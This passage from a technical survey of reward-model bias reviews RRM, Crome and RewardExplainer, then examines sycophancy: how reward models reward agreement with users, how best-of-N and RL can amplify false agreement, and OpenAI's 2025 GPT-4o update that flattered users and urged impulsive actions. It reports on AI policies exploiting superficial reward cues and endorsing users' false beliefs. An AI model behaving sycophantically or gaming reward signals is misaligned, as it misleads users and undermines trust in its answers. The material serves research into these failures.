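| Original pairs | 97.77% | 51.54% | 78.54% | 94.58% | 80.61% |
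| With borrowed answers (RRM) | 96.51% | 65.57% | 83.90% | 90.62% | 84.15% |

The gain on Chat Hard is about as large as the net gain across all four categories. Many of the wrong answers in Chat Hard are fluent replies to a slightly different request, so training on borrowed answers gives the model practice at nearly the same task.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the Reasoning score fell because artefacts matter less in maths and coding. That could explain the lack of a gain, but not a loss of four points. The tie labels are another possible cause. When a correct proof and a faulty one both appear under a question about cooking, the pair counts as a tie, even though only one proof is correct. A smaller reward model, built from Gemma-2-2b-it, also lost about two points on Reasoning while its average rose from 71.0% to 72.3%.

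The same problem arises with safety, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. An unsafe answer stays unsafe under any prompt, but the rules can label it as tied with a safe answer, or as the winner because it is on topic. They propose screening the new pairs with a separate safety model or written principles, but leave this to future work.

They tested the reward models by using them for best-of-N selection among answers from Gemma-2-9b-it, and by using them to pick the best and worst of five sampled answers as pairs for training the same model with DPO. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, with length in characters.

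| Reward model and use | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best of 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM, best of 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
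| ODIN, DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |

The plain win rate is more informative than the length-controlled one. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favor long answers, yet RRM's answers won slightly more often while being between just over half and three-quarters as long. The much larger rise in the length-controlled rate comes mostly from the length adjustment. ODIN, which splits the score into a quality part and a length part, produced even shorter answers but lost more of the plain comparisons.

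Removing the ties made almost no difference. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the policy scored 8.44 without them and 8.31 with them, compared with 7.27 using the ordinary reward model. This is surprising, because ties between two off-topic answers seem like the most direct way to teach a reward model to ignore form. Most of the benefit apparently comes from the comparisons between a relevant answer and a borrowed one.

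### A reward model could check relevance first

Liu and colleagues also claim to prove that training on the enlarged dataset removes the arrow from the artefact to the label. They argue that if the arrow remained, the label would vary with the artefact even when the signal stayed the same, which the new comparisons contradict. But the enlarged dataset still contains the original pairs with their original labels. If people chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, those labels still depend on length.

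The following counterexample is hypothetical and does not come from the paper. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this prompt | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Borrowed from another prompt | 0 | 0 |

This model fits the new labels almost perfectly. A relevant answer beats a borrowed one with a probability above 0.9999, and two borrowed answers tie. The model also reproduces the 60:40 split among equally good answers in the original pairs. But it keeps the full length bonus of 0.4 between relevant answers, and a trained policy writes almost only relevant answers. So the new data would have taught the model to check relevance first and then reward length as before.

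If a reward model couldn't detect relevance and used length as its only feature, adding all 14 new comparisons per pair would shrink its length bonus from 0.405 to 0.027. The data alone can't determine whether a real network would suppress the length bonus everywhere, which may be simpler to learn, or only in off-topic answers.

Liu and colleagues planted a cue by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on that data. Next they sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it and added the same prefix to each answer with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. The RRM picked prefixed answers less often than the ordinary model did. They found the same in a second test, where they planted bold text and an emoji in the training data and measured how often the models picked answers with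 the emoji.

This counts against the strongest version of the objection. All the candidates were answers to the given prompt, so a model that ignored the prefix only in off-topic answers would have picked prefixed answers as often as the ordinary model did. But a fixed phrase should be among the easiest cues to unlearn. Its wording never changes and it has no connection with quality, so each borrowed answer that contains it and loses is a clean counterexample. Length, by contrast, correlates with real quality in the original pairs, so training can still favor using it there.

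Evidence on length is mixed. The shorter answers in the table suggest that RRM suppresses length bias among relevant answers. But when Srivastava and colleagues retrained RRM as a baseline for their own method, using only UltraFeedback instead of the larger mixture, their DPO policy wrote longer answers with RRM than with the ordinary reward model (3,774 characters against 3,572). They also tested both models on 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the right answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one, so a preference for length would be misleading. RRM did only slightly better, getting 68.6% right against 65.3% for the ordinary model.

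RRM's results on RewardBench 2 suggest that it mainly learned relevance. RRM raised accuracy from 58.6% to 75.2% in the Focus category, which tests whether a reward model recognises a good, on-topic answer. In the other five categories, the changes ranged from −3.0 to +3.8 points.

### Changing quality and leaving style alone

RRM's limitation is that it adds no new comparisons between two relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, adds them by editing features that should matter. They argue that a list of spurious features would never be complete, but that the qualities that make an answer good are few enough for a language model to name.

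The method takes each preference pair through these steps:

1. A language model, which they call the oracle, lists the qualities that matter for this prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. The oracle makes the chosen answer worse on one of these qualities. The original should beat the degraded version.
3. The oracle makes the rejected answer better on one quality. The improved version should beat the original.
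4. Pairs of answers, both original and edited, reappear under an unrelated question with a tie label.
5. A reward model trained on the original data checks the new pairs, and only those it finds difficult or gets wrong stay in.

One example starts from a request for a table of two possible causes of global warming. The accuracy upgrade explains how greenhouse gases trap heat and how darker land surfaces absorb more radiation. The conciseness upgrade states the same causes in fewer words. Both should beat the original rejected answer, although one is longer and the other shorter. In another example, the answers to a question about programming for two kinds of serial connection are both descriptions of a Renaissance comedy. Neither should win because both are irrelevant to the question.

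The ties use an unrelated question because a change in quality usually changes style too. Srivastava and colleagues mention clarity, which tends to alter an answer's length. Greater clarity should not raise the score of an answer to an unrelated question, so the tie trains the model to ignore the difference in length as well. The objection about relevance applies to these ties as much as to RRM's, because a model can learn to ignore length in off-topic answers while still letting it affect the scores of relevant ones. Step 3 offers better protection because a conciseness upgrade is a relevant answer that is preferred for being shorter.

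Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma-2-9b-it, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. They tried both the pairwise design that RRM uses and ordinary Bradley-Terry scoring. Their figures are averages over three training runs.

| Reward model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
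| Pairwise, ordinary | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome's RewardBench average has a standard deviation below 0.3 points between runs, so its lead over RRM is not due to chance. The lead comes mostly from the Safety category and, in the pairwise design, Reasoning. Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs fell slightly, from 74.6% to 74.0% in the pairwise design, as expected of a model that has stopped using cues that predict those labels.

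On reWordBench, the set of altered RewardBench pairs described earlier, Crome's pairwise model beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations that Srivastava and colleagues reproduced, by 9.1 points on average. But nearly three-quarters of that net gain came from the swap of the maths answer formats and three alterations that appear to be jailbreak prompts. On answers with extra code appended, Crome scored 31 points below RRM.

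Part of Crome's gain also comes from its higher accuracy on the unaltered pairs. Srivastava and colleagues calculated the percentage drop in each pairwise model's accuracy from RewardBench's original pairs to the altered versions. The drop was 21.8% for the ordinary model, 21.5% for RRM and 19.8% for Crome. Crome is much more accurate than the other two models, but by this measure it is only slightly more stable.

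### Better choices, answers almost as long

Crome also selected better answers in best-of-N. When GPT-4 judged the selections on RewardBench's prompts, Crome's choice from four answers beat RRM's in 28.0% of cases and lost in 14.1%. With 32 answers, it won in 45.5% and lost in 22.0%. The remaining cases were ties. On GSM8K maths problems, Crome selected correct answers more often than either alternative at every N.

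The results on harmful requests are more sobering. WildGuardTest measures how often a model complies with prompts that it should refuse:

| Reward model | Best of 2 | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.8% | 38.5% | 42.1% |
| RRM | 32.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Crome | 32.2% | 36.4% | 39.4% |

Choosing from more answers made the output more harmful under all three reward models, but the increase was slower with Crome. The rate of refusing harmless prompts was about the same with Crome as with the others, around 6% at N = 32, so the improvement didn't come from refusing prompts indiscriminately.

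In the DPO experiment, Crome's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model. Without length control, its win rate was 78.5%, between those of the other two. Its answers averaged 3,445 characters, only 4% shorter than those from the policy trained with the ordinary model.

That is hard to reconcile with Crome's score of 83.1% on the 1,105 pairs in which the right answer is the shorter one. Srivastava and colleagues take this score as strong evidence that Crome prioritises content over verbosity, but it may show only that Crome identifies right answers more often. In safety tests, the right answer is often a short refusal, so a 10-point gain on Safety would raise the score even if Crome's length bias had not changed. A fairer test would also include pairs in which the longer answer is right, or use one answer rewritten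 at several lengths.

### Which of the added pairs help

Srivastava and colleagues tried adding several kinds of tied pairs to the edited pairs. One kind consists of an answer and its paraphrase. Another consists of the chosen answer and a version of the rejected answer, rewritten to match the chosen answer's content but keep its own style. The figures below are gains over RRM, in points, for the pairwise design.

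| Pairs added | RewardBench | Chat Hard only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades and downgrades, no ties | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| With unrelated-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| With paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| With matched-content ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| With unrelated-question and matched-content ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

The edited pairs alone, without any ties, produce most of the improvement. Adding ties under unrelated questions helps on RewardBench, mainly in Chat Hard, where many wrong answers address a slightly different request. On reWordBench, which tests sensitivity to form more directly, the improvement with these ties was slightly smaller than with no ties. Matched-content ties, which compare two relevant answers, did best there. This fits the suspicion that reward models mostly learn relevance from off-topic comparisons.

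More data doesn't explain Crome's lead over RRM. Giving RRM 25% or 50% more examples left its RewardBench average at about 82.6%, while Crome still reached 86% when trained on two-thirds of its data. Writing the edits cost about $120, compared with $300 for training the reward model.

Crome's lead narrowed with better preference data. With 20,000 pairs from the Skywork collection instead of UltraFeedback, Crome averaged 90.4% over the four RewardBench categories, compared with 88.6% for RRM and 85.4% for ordinary training. Its advantage over RRM on Safety fell from 12 points with UltraFeedback to about one. Much of Crome's gain in the main experiment probably came from adding information about safety that UltraFeedback lacks.

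On RewardBench 2, Crome's overall accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 58.0% for ordinary training and 62.0% for RRM. But it did about two points worse than ordinary training on maths and on following precise instructions.

### When the oracle has the same bias

Crome does not require the developer to list spurious cues, but it relies on the oracle to list the qualities that make an answer good. The oracle also writes the edits, and the instruction given to the oracle determines each pair's label. If the oracle lists a well-organised layout as a quality in its own right, it will upgrade answers by adding headings and bullets, and the reward model will learn to prefer answers that have them.

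That risk is realistic, since GPT-4 Turbo favored bold text in the earlier formatting tests. In the global warming example, the accuracy upgrade makes the answer longer by adding information, but an oracle that treats detail as accuracy would add length without information. Ties under an unrelated question can't be relied on to undo this, for the reason already given. Checking the edits would catch those that failed but miss any bias the checker shares with the oracle.

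Two of Srivastava and colleagues' experiments address part of the concern. In the first, they replaced Gemini with a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B-IT. The pairwise model then averaged 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, both lower than with Gemini but still above RRM. This shows that the method still works with a less capable oracle. It is a weak test for a shared bias, though, because two language models from the same company may well have similar biases.

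The second, more relevant experiment replaced the oracle's list with five fixed attributes that are usually spurious (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice) and made the edits along those. Accuracy on RewardBench was clearly lower than Crome's. Choosing the wrong attributes therefore hurts accuracy, and no later step corrects for it. A real oracle's mistakes would probably be subtler, such as including one or two spurious attributes in a mostly sensible list.

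Srivastava and colleagues also asked whether the reward model merely copies its oracle. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% when it judged RewardBench directly, while the reward model built with its help scored 87.9%. With Gemma as the oracle, the figures were 83.0% and 85.2%. Both reward models outscored their oracles, but this doesn't rule out copying, because they also learned from UltraFeedback's labels, which the oracles never saw as training data for this task. On Safety, where Crome improved most, it scored 87.0% and Gemini scored 86.3%, so the reward model seems to have improved only to about its oracle's level.

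I would want to see a developer deliberately give the oracle a known bias, such as treating bullet points as a sign of quality. The resulting reward model's preference for bullet points would show how much of an oracle's bias passes to the reward model.

### Inferring the cues from the scores

A third approach is to find out which cues a particular reward model uses and then build pairs that target them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find the cues. The language model reads a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer, and writes short descriptions of what the reward model may have rewarded, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

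A plausible description can be wrong, so each one is tested on the reward model. A second language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the description is right, the first score should rise and the second should fall. In one example, the task was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One answer simply stated v = 4 with 95% confidence, and the other worked through numbered steps to v = 24. Both are wrong, but RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, gave the first 2.4 and the second 4.8. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the first raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the second lowered its score by 3.6.

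These tests also provide the training signal. GPT-4o wrote descriptions for 4,825 pairs, and the explainer learned to imitate them. It then proposed several descriptions for each of 4,000 further pairs. Descriptions that passed both tests became the chosen examples for DPO, and an equal number of the others became the rejected examples. With the smallest explainer, this raised the share of descriptions that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4% for FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, the reward model that strongly favors bold text. GPT-4o reached 35.6% without such training. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of descriptions would pass both tests. The explainer is therefore informative, but about half of its descriptions still fail.

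To look for biases, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 pairs per reward model. They kept a description only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference on that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six cues:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or technical wording that makes an answer sound expert
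- restating details the user has already given
- extra applications beyond what the user asked for
- stronger, more definite wording
- precise ranges of uncertainty that make an answer look well calibrated

Some of these cues, such as restating the user's details, would be hard to think of in advance. Others were less of a discovery, because the prompt used to produce the explainer's first training examples already named unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and about a fifth of the training pairs came from datasets built to show known biases. It is also doubtful that the last cue, a precise statement of uncertainty, is a bias, since such a statement is helpful when accurate. The method still requires a judgment about which cues are spurious, and here much of that judgment came from GPT-5.5.

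The repair follows Bharadwaj et al.'s method. GPT-4o adds one of the cues to each rejected answer, and a second call checks that the chosen answer is still better and that only the rejected one has the cue. For RM-Mistral-7B, about 3,000 attempts yielded 775 pairs. He et al. fine-tuned the reward model on a mix of these and an equal number of ordinary pairs. All the new labels penalise the cue, so the repair also risks overcorrection.

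The control was fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. It matters because any extra training may raise scores on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, which test resistance to superficial cues. JudgeBench measures general accuracy.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | None | 70.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
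| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| | With cue pairs | 77.8% | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| | With cue pairs | 78.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9% | 75.8% | 70.7% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| | With cue pairs | 78.0% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone account for 60% to 70% of each improvement. The cue pairs add about 3 points for FsfairX and 2.5 for RM-Mistral on that test, and 5.3 and 4.4 points on JudgeBiasBench. The Skywork model, whose developers had already curated its data heavily, gained less than half a point on either test from the cue pairs and lost 1.2 points on JudgeBench compared with the control. He et al. did not train a policy against any of the repaired models.

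In RewardHackBench's sycophancy category, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of all three reward models by 2.4 to 5.2 points. Including the cue pairs brought FsfairX and RM-Mistral slightly above their original accuracy, while the Skywork model stayed 2.4 points below its original accuracy.

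## Agreement with the user as a cue

Agreement with the user depends on both the prompt and the answer, whereas length and bullet points are visible in the answer alone. For example, the answer "No, the Great Wall of China is far too narrow to see from the Moon" corrects a user who wrote "I'm fairly sure you can see it" and agrees with one who wrote "I doubt you can see it".

Methods that remove only features of the answer therefore don't remove agreement as a cue. In RRM's causal graph, the artefact depends only on the two answers, so agreement counts as part of the legitimate signal. The answers RRM borrows from other prompts don't help either, because an answer about bicycle repair neither agrees nor disagrees with a user's claim about the Great Wall.

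Rewriting an answer to be more flattering doesn't isolate agreement with the user. The sycophantic rewrites that Bharadwaj and colleagues used contain phrases such as "You're absolutely right to ask". A reward model can learn to penalise those phrases and still favour a plainly worded answer that endorses the user's false belief.

### Changing only the user's view

To isolate agreement, the developer keeps the question and both answers fixed and changes what the user claims to believe:

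| User's stated view | "No, you can't see it" (correct) | "Yes, you can see it" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| "I doubt you can see it" (right) | Agrees, chosen | Disagrees, rejected |
| "I'm fairly sure you can" (wrong) | Disagrees, chosen | Agrees, rejected |

The labels are the same in both rows, because the user's belief has no effect on what is visible from the Moon. A reward model that relied only on agreement would get the first row right and the second wrong.

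The four scores also measure the bias. Suppose the correct answer's lead is 1.5 points when the user is right and −0.3 when the user is wrong. If agreement adds a fixed bonus, that bonus is half the difference between the two leads, or 0.9 points. Correctness contributes their average, 0.6 points.

Ordinary data fills the cells unevenly. Take an invented dataset of 100 factual questions in which the user states a view, the user is right 70% of the time, and the correct answer is always the chosen one. The developer then adds a second copy of each question with the opposite view:

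| Type of answer | Original data | With the opposite views added |
|---|---|---|
| User right, answer agrees (chosen) | 70 | 100 |
| User right, answer disagrees (rejected) | 70 | 100 |
| User wrong, answer agrees (rejected) | 30 | 100 |
| User wrong, answer disagrees (chosen) | 30 | 100 |
| Share of pairs in which the agreeing answer wins | 70% | 50% |

A reward model whose only input was agreement would give agreement a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 when trained on the original data and zero when trained on the enlarged set. The bonus arises even though no rater in this example favoured flattery, because users are usually right.

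A real reward model also has some information about which answer is correct. Suppose its own judgement, independent of the user's, is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 65% of the time on hard ones. The best predictor of the original labels adds the log-odds of the two judgements. On easy questions the model's judgement contributes 2.94, which outweighs the user's 0.85. On hard questions it contributes only 0.62, so the model scores the user's answer higher whenever the two judgements conflict.

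Filling the cells therefore lowers accuracy on the hard questions in the original data from 70% to 65%, because the model no longer uses the user's view as evidence. The loss is probably worth accepting. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a belief learns nothing if it repeats the belief back, and a policy optimised against the bonus for agreement would agree far more often than 70% of the time.

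The labels have to come from an answer key, or from raters who judged the answers without seeing the user's view. Otherwise, raters who prefer agreement would put the bias back into the new pairs. Questions of opinion may have no correct answer, but the developer can still require the gap between two answers' scores to stay the same when the user's opinion changes. That rule shouldn't extend to everything users say about themselves, because a statement like "I think I'd enjoy a vegetarian restaurant more" should change the recommendation.

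### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public preference dataset, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used the features to predict which answer people had chosen, and were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs. This was about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

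With the other features held fixed, matching the user's beliefs made an answer more likely to win. It was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. GPT-4 can't have judged truthfulness perfectly, so some of the weight on agreement may reflect correctness that GPT-4 missed, as in the invented dataset.

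*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the preference for validation depends on whether the user's claim is valid. The preference is common where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user states a true fact. People's choices in the Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf datasets often reward the more validating answer, while choices in the Community Alignment dataset often penalise it. The paper concludes that a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for good reasons, but a model trained on it may still learn a broad link between agreement and reward. This explanation is better supported than a general human taste for flattery.

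Using a language model as the rater doesn't reliably avoid the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward to preferences that Gemma gave when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The reward is a weighted sum of named criteria, so its weights are easy to read. The weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to compare answers that endorsed a user's mistake with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the bias, because the endorsements were the best of 4,096 samples as scored by a related reward model, while the bare corrections gave no explanation. The endorsement usually scored below corrections that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions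 it still scored higher 45% of the time. This fits the idea that a reward model relies on the user's view when it can't tell which answer is correct.

Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up and, unlike the imagined user, didn't hold the misconceptions. So more ratings of the same kind probably wouldn't remove the bias.

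### When optimisation increases false agreement

Optimisation responds to everything that raises a reward model's score, so the bonus for agreement doesn't determine a policy's behaviour by itself. Shapira and colleagues work out whether the bonus or the other influences have the stronger effect. They define a policy's sycophancy as its average probability of endorsing the user's view on prompts where that view is false. This excludes agreement with a user who is right and mistakes that no user suggested.

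Take one such prompt, and let p be the starting policy's probability of endorsing the false view. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over endorsing answers and m₀ the average over the others, where β is the weight of the KL penalty as before. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight.) At the optimum,

change in probability of endorsing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / ( p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ ).

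Endorsement rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. When optimisation is weak (large β), the condition is that endorsing answers have the higher average reward. As optimisation gets stronger, the exponential gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so comparing average rewards can wrongly predict whether endorsement rises.

Best-of-N behaves similarly. If U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, then

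change in probability of endorsing = N × Cov( endorses, U^(N−1) ).

Raising N concentrates the weight U^(N−1) on the highest-ranked answers, so in principle a small N can reduce sycophancy while a large N increases it. Suppose, for example, that a policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten endorsements are clumsy and score 0, but one in ten is persuasive and scores 2. These numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues describe the same kind of reversal.

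| N | Chance that the selected answer endorses the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 16 | 39% |
| 64 | 86% |

Corrections score higher on average than endorsements, 1.0 against 0.2, and a test at N = 4 would suggest that the reward model discourages sycophancy. At N = 64, the samples usually include a persuasive endorsement, which gets the highest score. The same reversal occurs in training with a KL penalty, where the endorsement rate falls to 21% at β = 1 but rises to 99.9% at β = 0.1.

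Shapira and colleagues say that a policy confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds for moderate optimisation, but with the scores above and β = 0.1, a policy that initially endorsed the belief in 0.1% of its answers would end up endorsing it in 69% of them.

Experiments on real models also give mixed results on whether optimizing against a reward model increases sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3. With more answers to choose from, the selected answer was less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the policy became more likely to repeat mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what the user hoped to hear. Some sycophancy was already present when this training began,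 so the reward model can't be its only source.

They also sampled 4,096 answers about each of the hardest misconceptions from a policy prompted to be sycophantic, then selected the best one. Even with a perfect judge that always ranked truthful answers higher, the selected answer was sycophantic for about 25% of the misconceptions, presumably because none of the samples was truthful. With the Claude 2 reward model, this rose to about 75%. The reward model did somewhat better when a request for truthful answers preceded the conversation it was scoring, so it could apparently identify truthful answers better than its ordinary scores reflected.

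### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an answer that endorses the user's view and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices exactly, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that people choose the endorsing answer.

Endorsing answers can win most of these comparisons while the reward still favours correction, because a few endorsements that people strongly reject can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. Suppose endorsing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons and 1% of the time in the rest. They win 54% overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, so the reward slightly favours correction.

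They also conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. If they are right, having other people rate the answers would be a simple way to partly reduce the bias, though Sharma and colleagues' results with crowdworkers show that independent raters can also believe a convincing falsehood.

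### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues' proposed remedy changes the reward during policy training and leaves the reward model's data alone. They look for the policy closest to the one that ordinary training would produce, among all policies that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting policy did. The solution subtracts a fixed penalty from every endorsing answer to a prompt with a false belief:

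corrected reward = r − λ, where λ = max( 0, β ln(m₁/m₀) ).

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero, because training would not have increased endorsement. In the invented example with β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.77 points and lowers endorsement from 99.9% back to 30%.

The method guarantees only that 30% rate, and it preserves whatever sycophancy the starting policy had. It also penalises all endorsements equally, so the reward still favours the persuasive ones. In the example, nearly all the remaining endorsements would be persuasive, compared with one in ten at the start, which could leave users worse off even though the overall rate is the same.

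The correction needs a detector for endorsement and a way to tell which users hold false beliefs. A developer who can reliably do both could use the same information to build four-cell pairs. Calculating λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one value for all prompts, which limits only the average and allows some prompts to get worse. They tested neither version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N by subtracting a linear agreement signal from the reward. However, Fein and colleagues got inconsistent results from removing such a direction.

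### How often the reward favours the error

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and similar sets. They added either a user's wrong suggestion or a first answer followed by a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

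Supportive answers had a higher average score than corrective ones on about 30–40% of prompts, a rate that was similar across the three reward models. Corrective answers scored higher on average on the other 60–70%, so a single figure for the whole dataset could hide a large group of prompts on which training wrongly favours supportive answers.

The instructions may also have changed the answers' tone, since an assistant told to support the user probably sounds warmer and more certain. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may be responding to this. They could have avoided the problem by scoring the same two answers under both user views. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. For example, one asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, but a colour preference is hardly a false belief.

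They then split the prompts by which group of answers scored higher and ran best-of-N with a different policy. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where supportive answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This is evidence that scores for answers written on request predict how best-of-N changes the answers a policy gives naturally. A PPO-trained version of that policy was also more sycophantic than the original, but comparing the two models can't show that the measured reward gap caused the difference.

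### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24–25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

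Thumbs ratings don't separate agreement from quality well. The rating comes from the person whose view is at stake, who has usually seen only one answer, so the data rarely shows how the same person would have rated a good correction. OpenAI's tests before release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users and tracked measures including thumbs ratings and preferences between answers. The results looked good, but they relied on much the same judgements as the new reward. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

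The episode shows that a change to the mix of rewards can pass a large developer's checks and still coincide with a clear rise in sycophancy. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company published no comparison with and without the thumbs signal. Its account also doesn't show that a reward model trained on preference pairs had learned to reward agreement. If OpenAI is right about the primary signal, part of the existing reward had been limiting sycophancy.

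### Few tests reach the policy

Few experiments train a reward model on preference pairs that vary the user's view independently of the correct answer, and then train a policy against that reward model. The closest ones do only part of this.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) builds prompts in which the user suggests either the correct or an incorrect answer, then varies how strongly agreement with the user correlates with correctness in the test set. An ordinary reward model was highly sensitive to this shift, with deviations above 0.15 in some cases. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests accuracy on answers that are flattering but wrong, and reports that its method was usually more accurate than ordinary training. Both results concern the reward model's judgements. So does the sycophancy test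 of the MMD penalty, which the next section covers with the other training objectives.

*From Constitutions to Control* measures behaviour more directly, by asking models for feedback on the same text after the user says they like it or dislike it. Penalising the sycophancy criterion in the reward narrowed the difference between the two sets of feedback, though some difference remained at the strongest penalties. The developer has to name sycophancy as a criterion and choose the penalty, so the result doesn't show whether crossed pairs alone would teach a reward model the same thing.

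Breaking the link between the user's view and the correct answer works at the policy level. Wei and colleagues (2023) did this by fine-tuning the policy directly on synthetic data, without a reward model. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, compared that approach with a reward that uses no answer key. The policy answers a true/false question many times and each time predicts how all the answers will split. It gets a higher reward for an answer that turns out to be more common than predicted across the group, and a further reward for accurate predictions.

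After this training, the policy changed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Fine-tuning on the synthetic data gave comparable results with considerably less computation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers did about as well as the new reward, so a developer doesn't need a learned reward model for questions with a known true or false answer. The method hasn't been tested on tasks that still depend on a learned reward model, such as giving feedback on an essay or advice about a quarrel, where there is no answer key for checking whether the user is right.

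## Training objectives that penalise dependence on a cue

Reweighting and added pairs change the reward model's training data. A developer can also keep the original comparisons and add a term to the loss that grows when the scores depend on a cue. Many researchers who have proposed such terms call them causal, which implies more than a weaker correlation between the score and a cue such as length.

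### The same answer with a different cue

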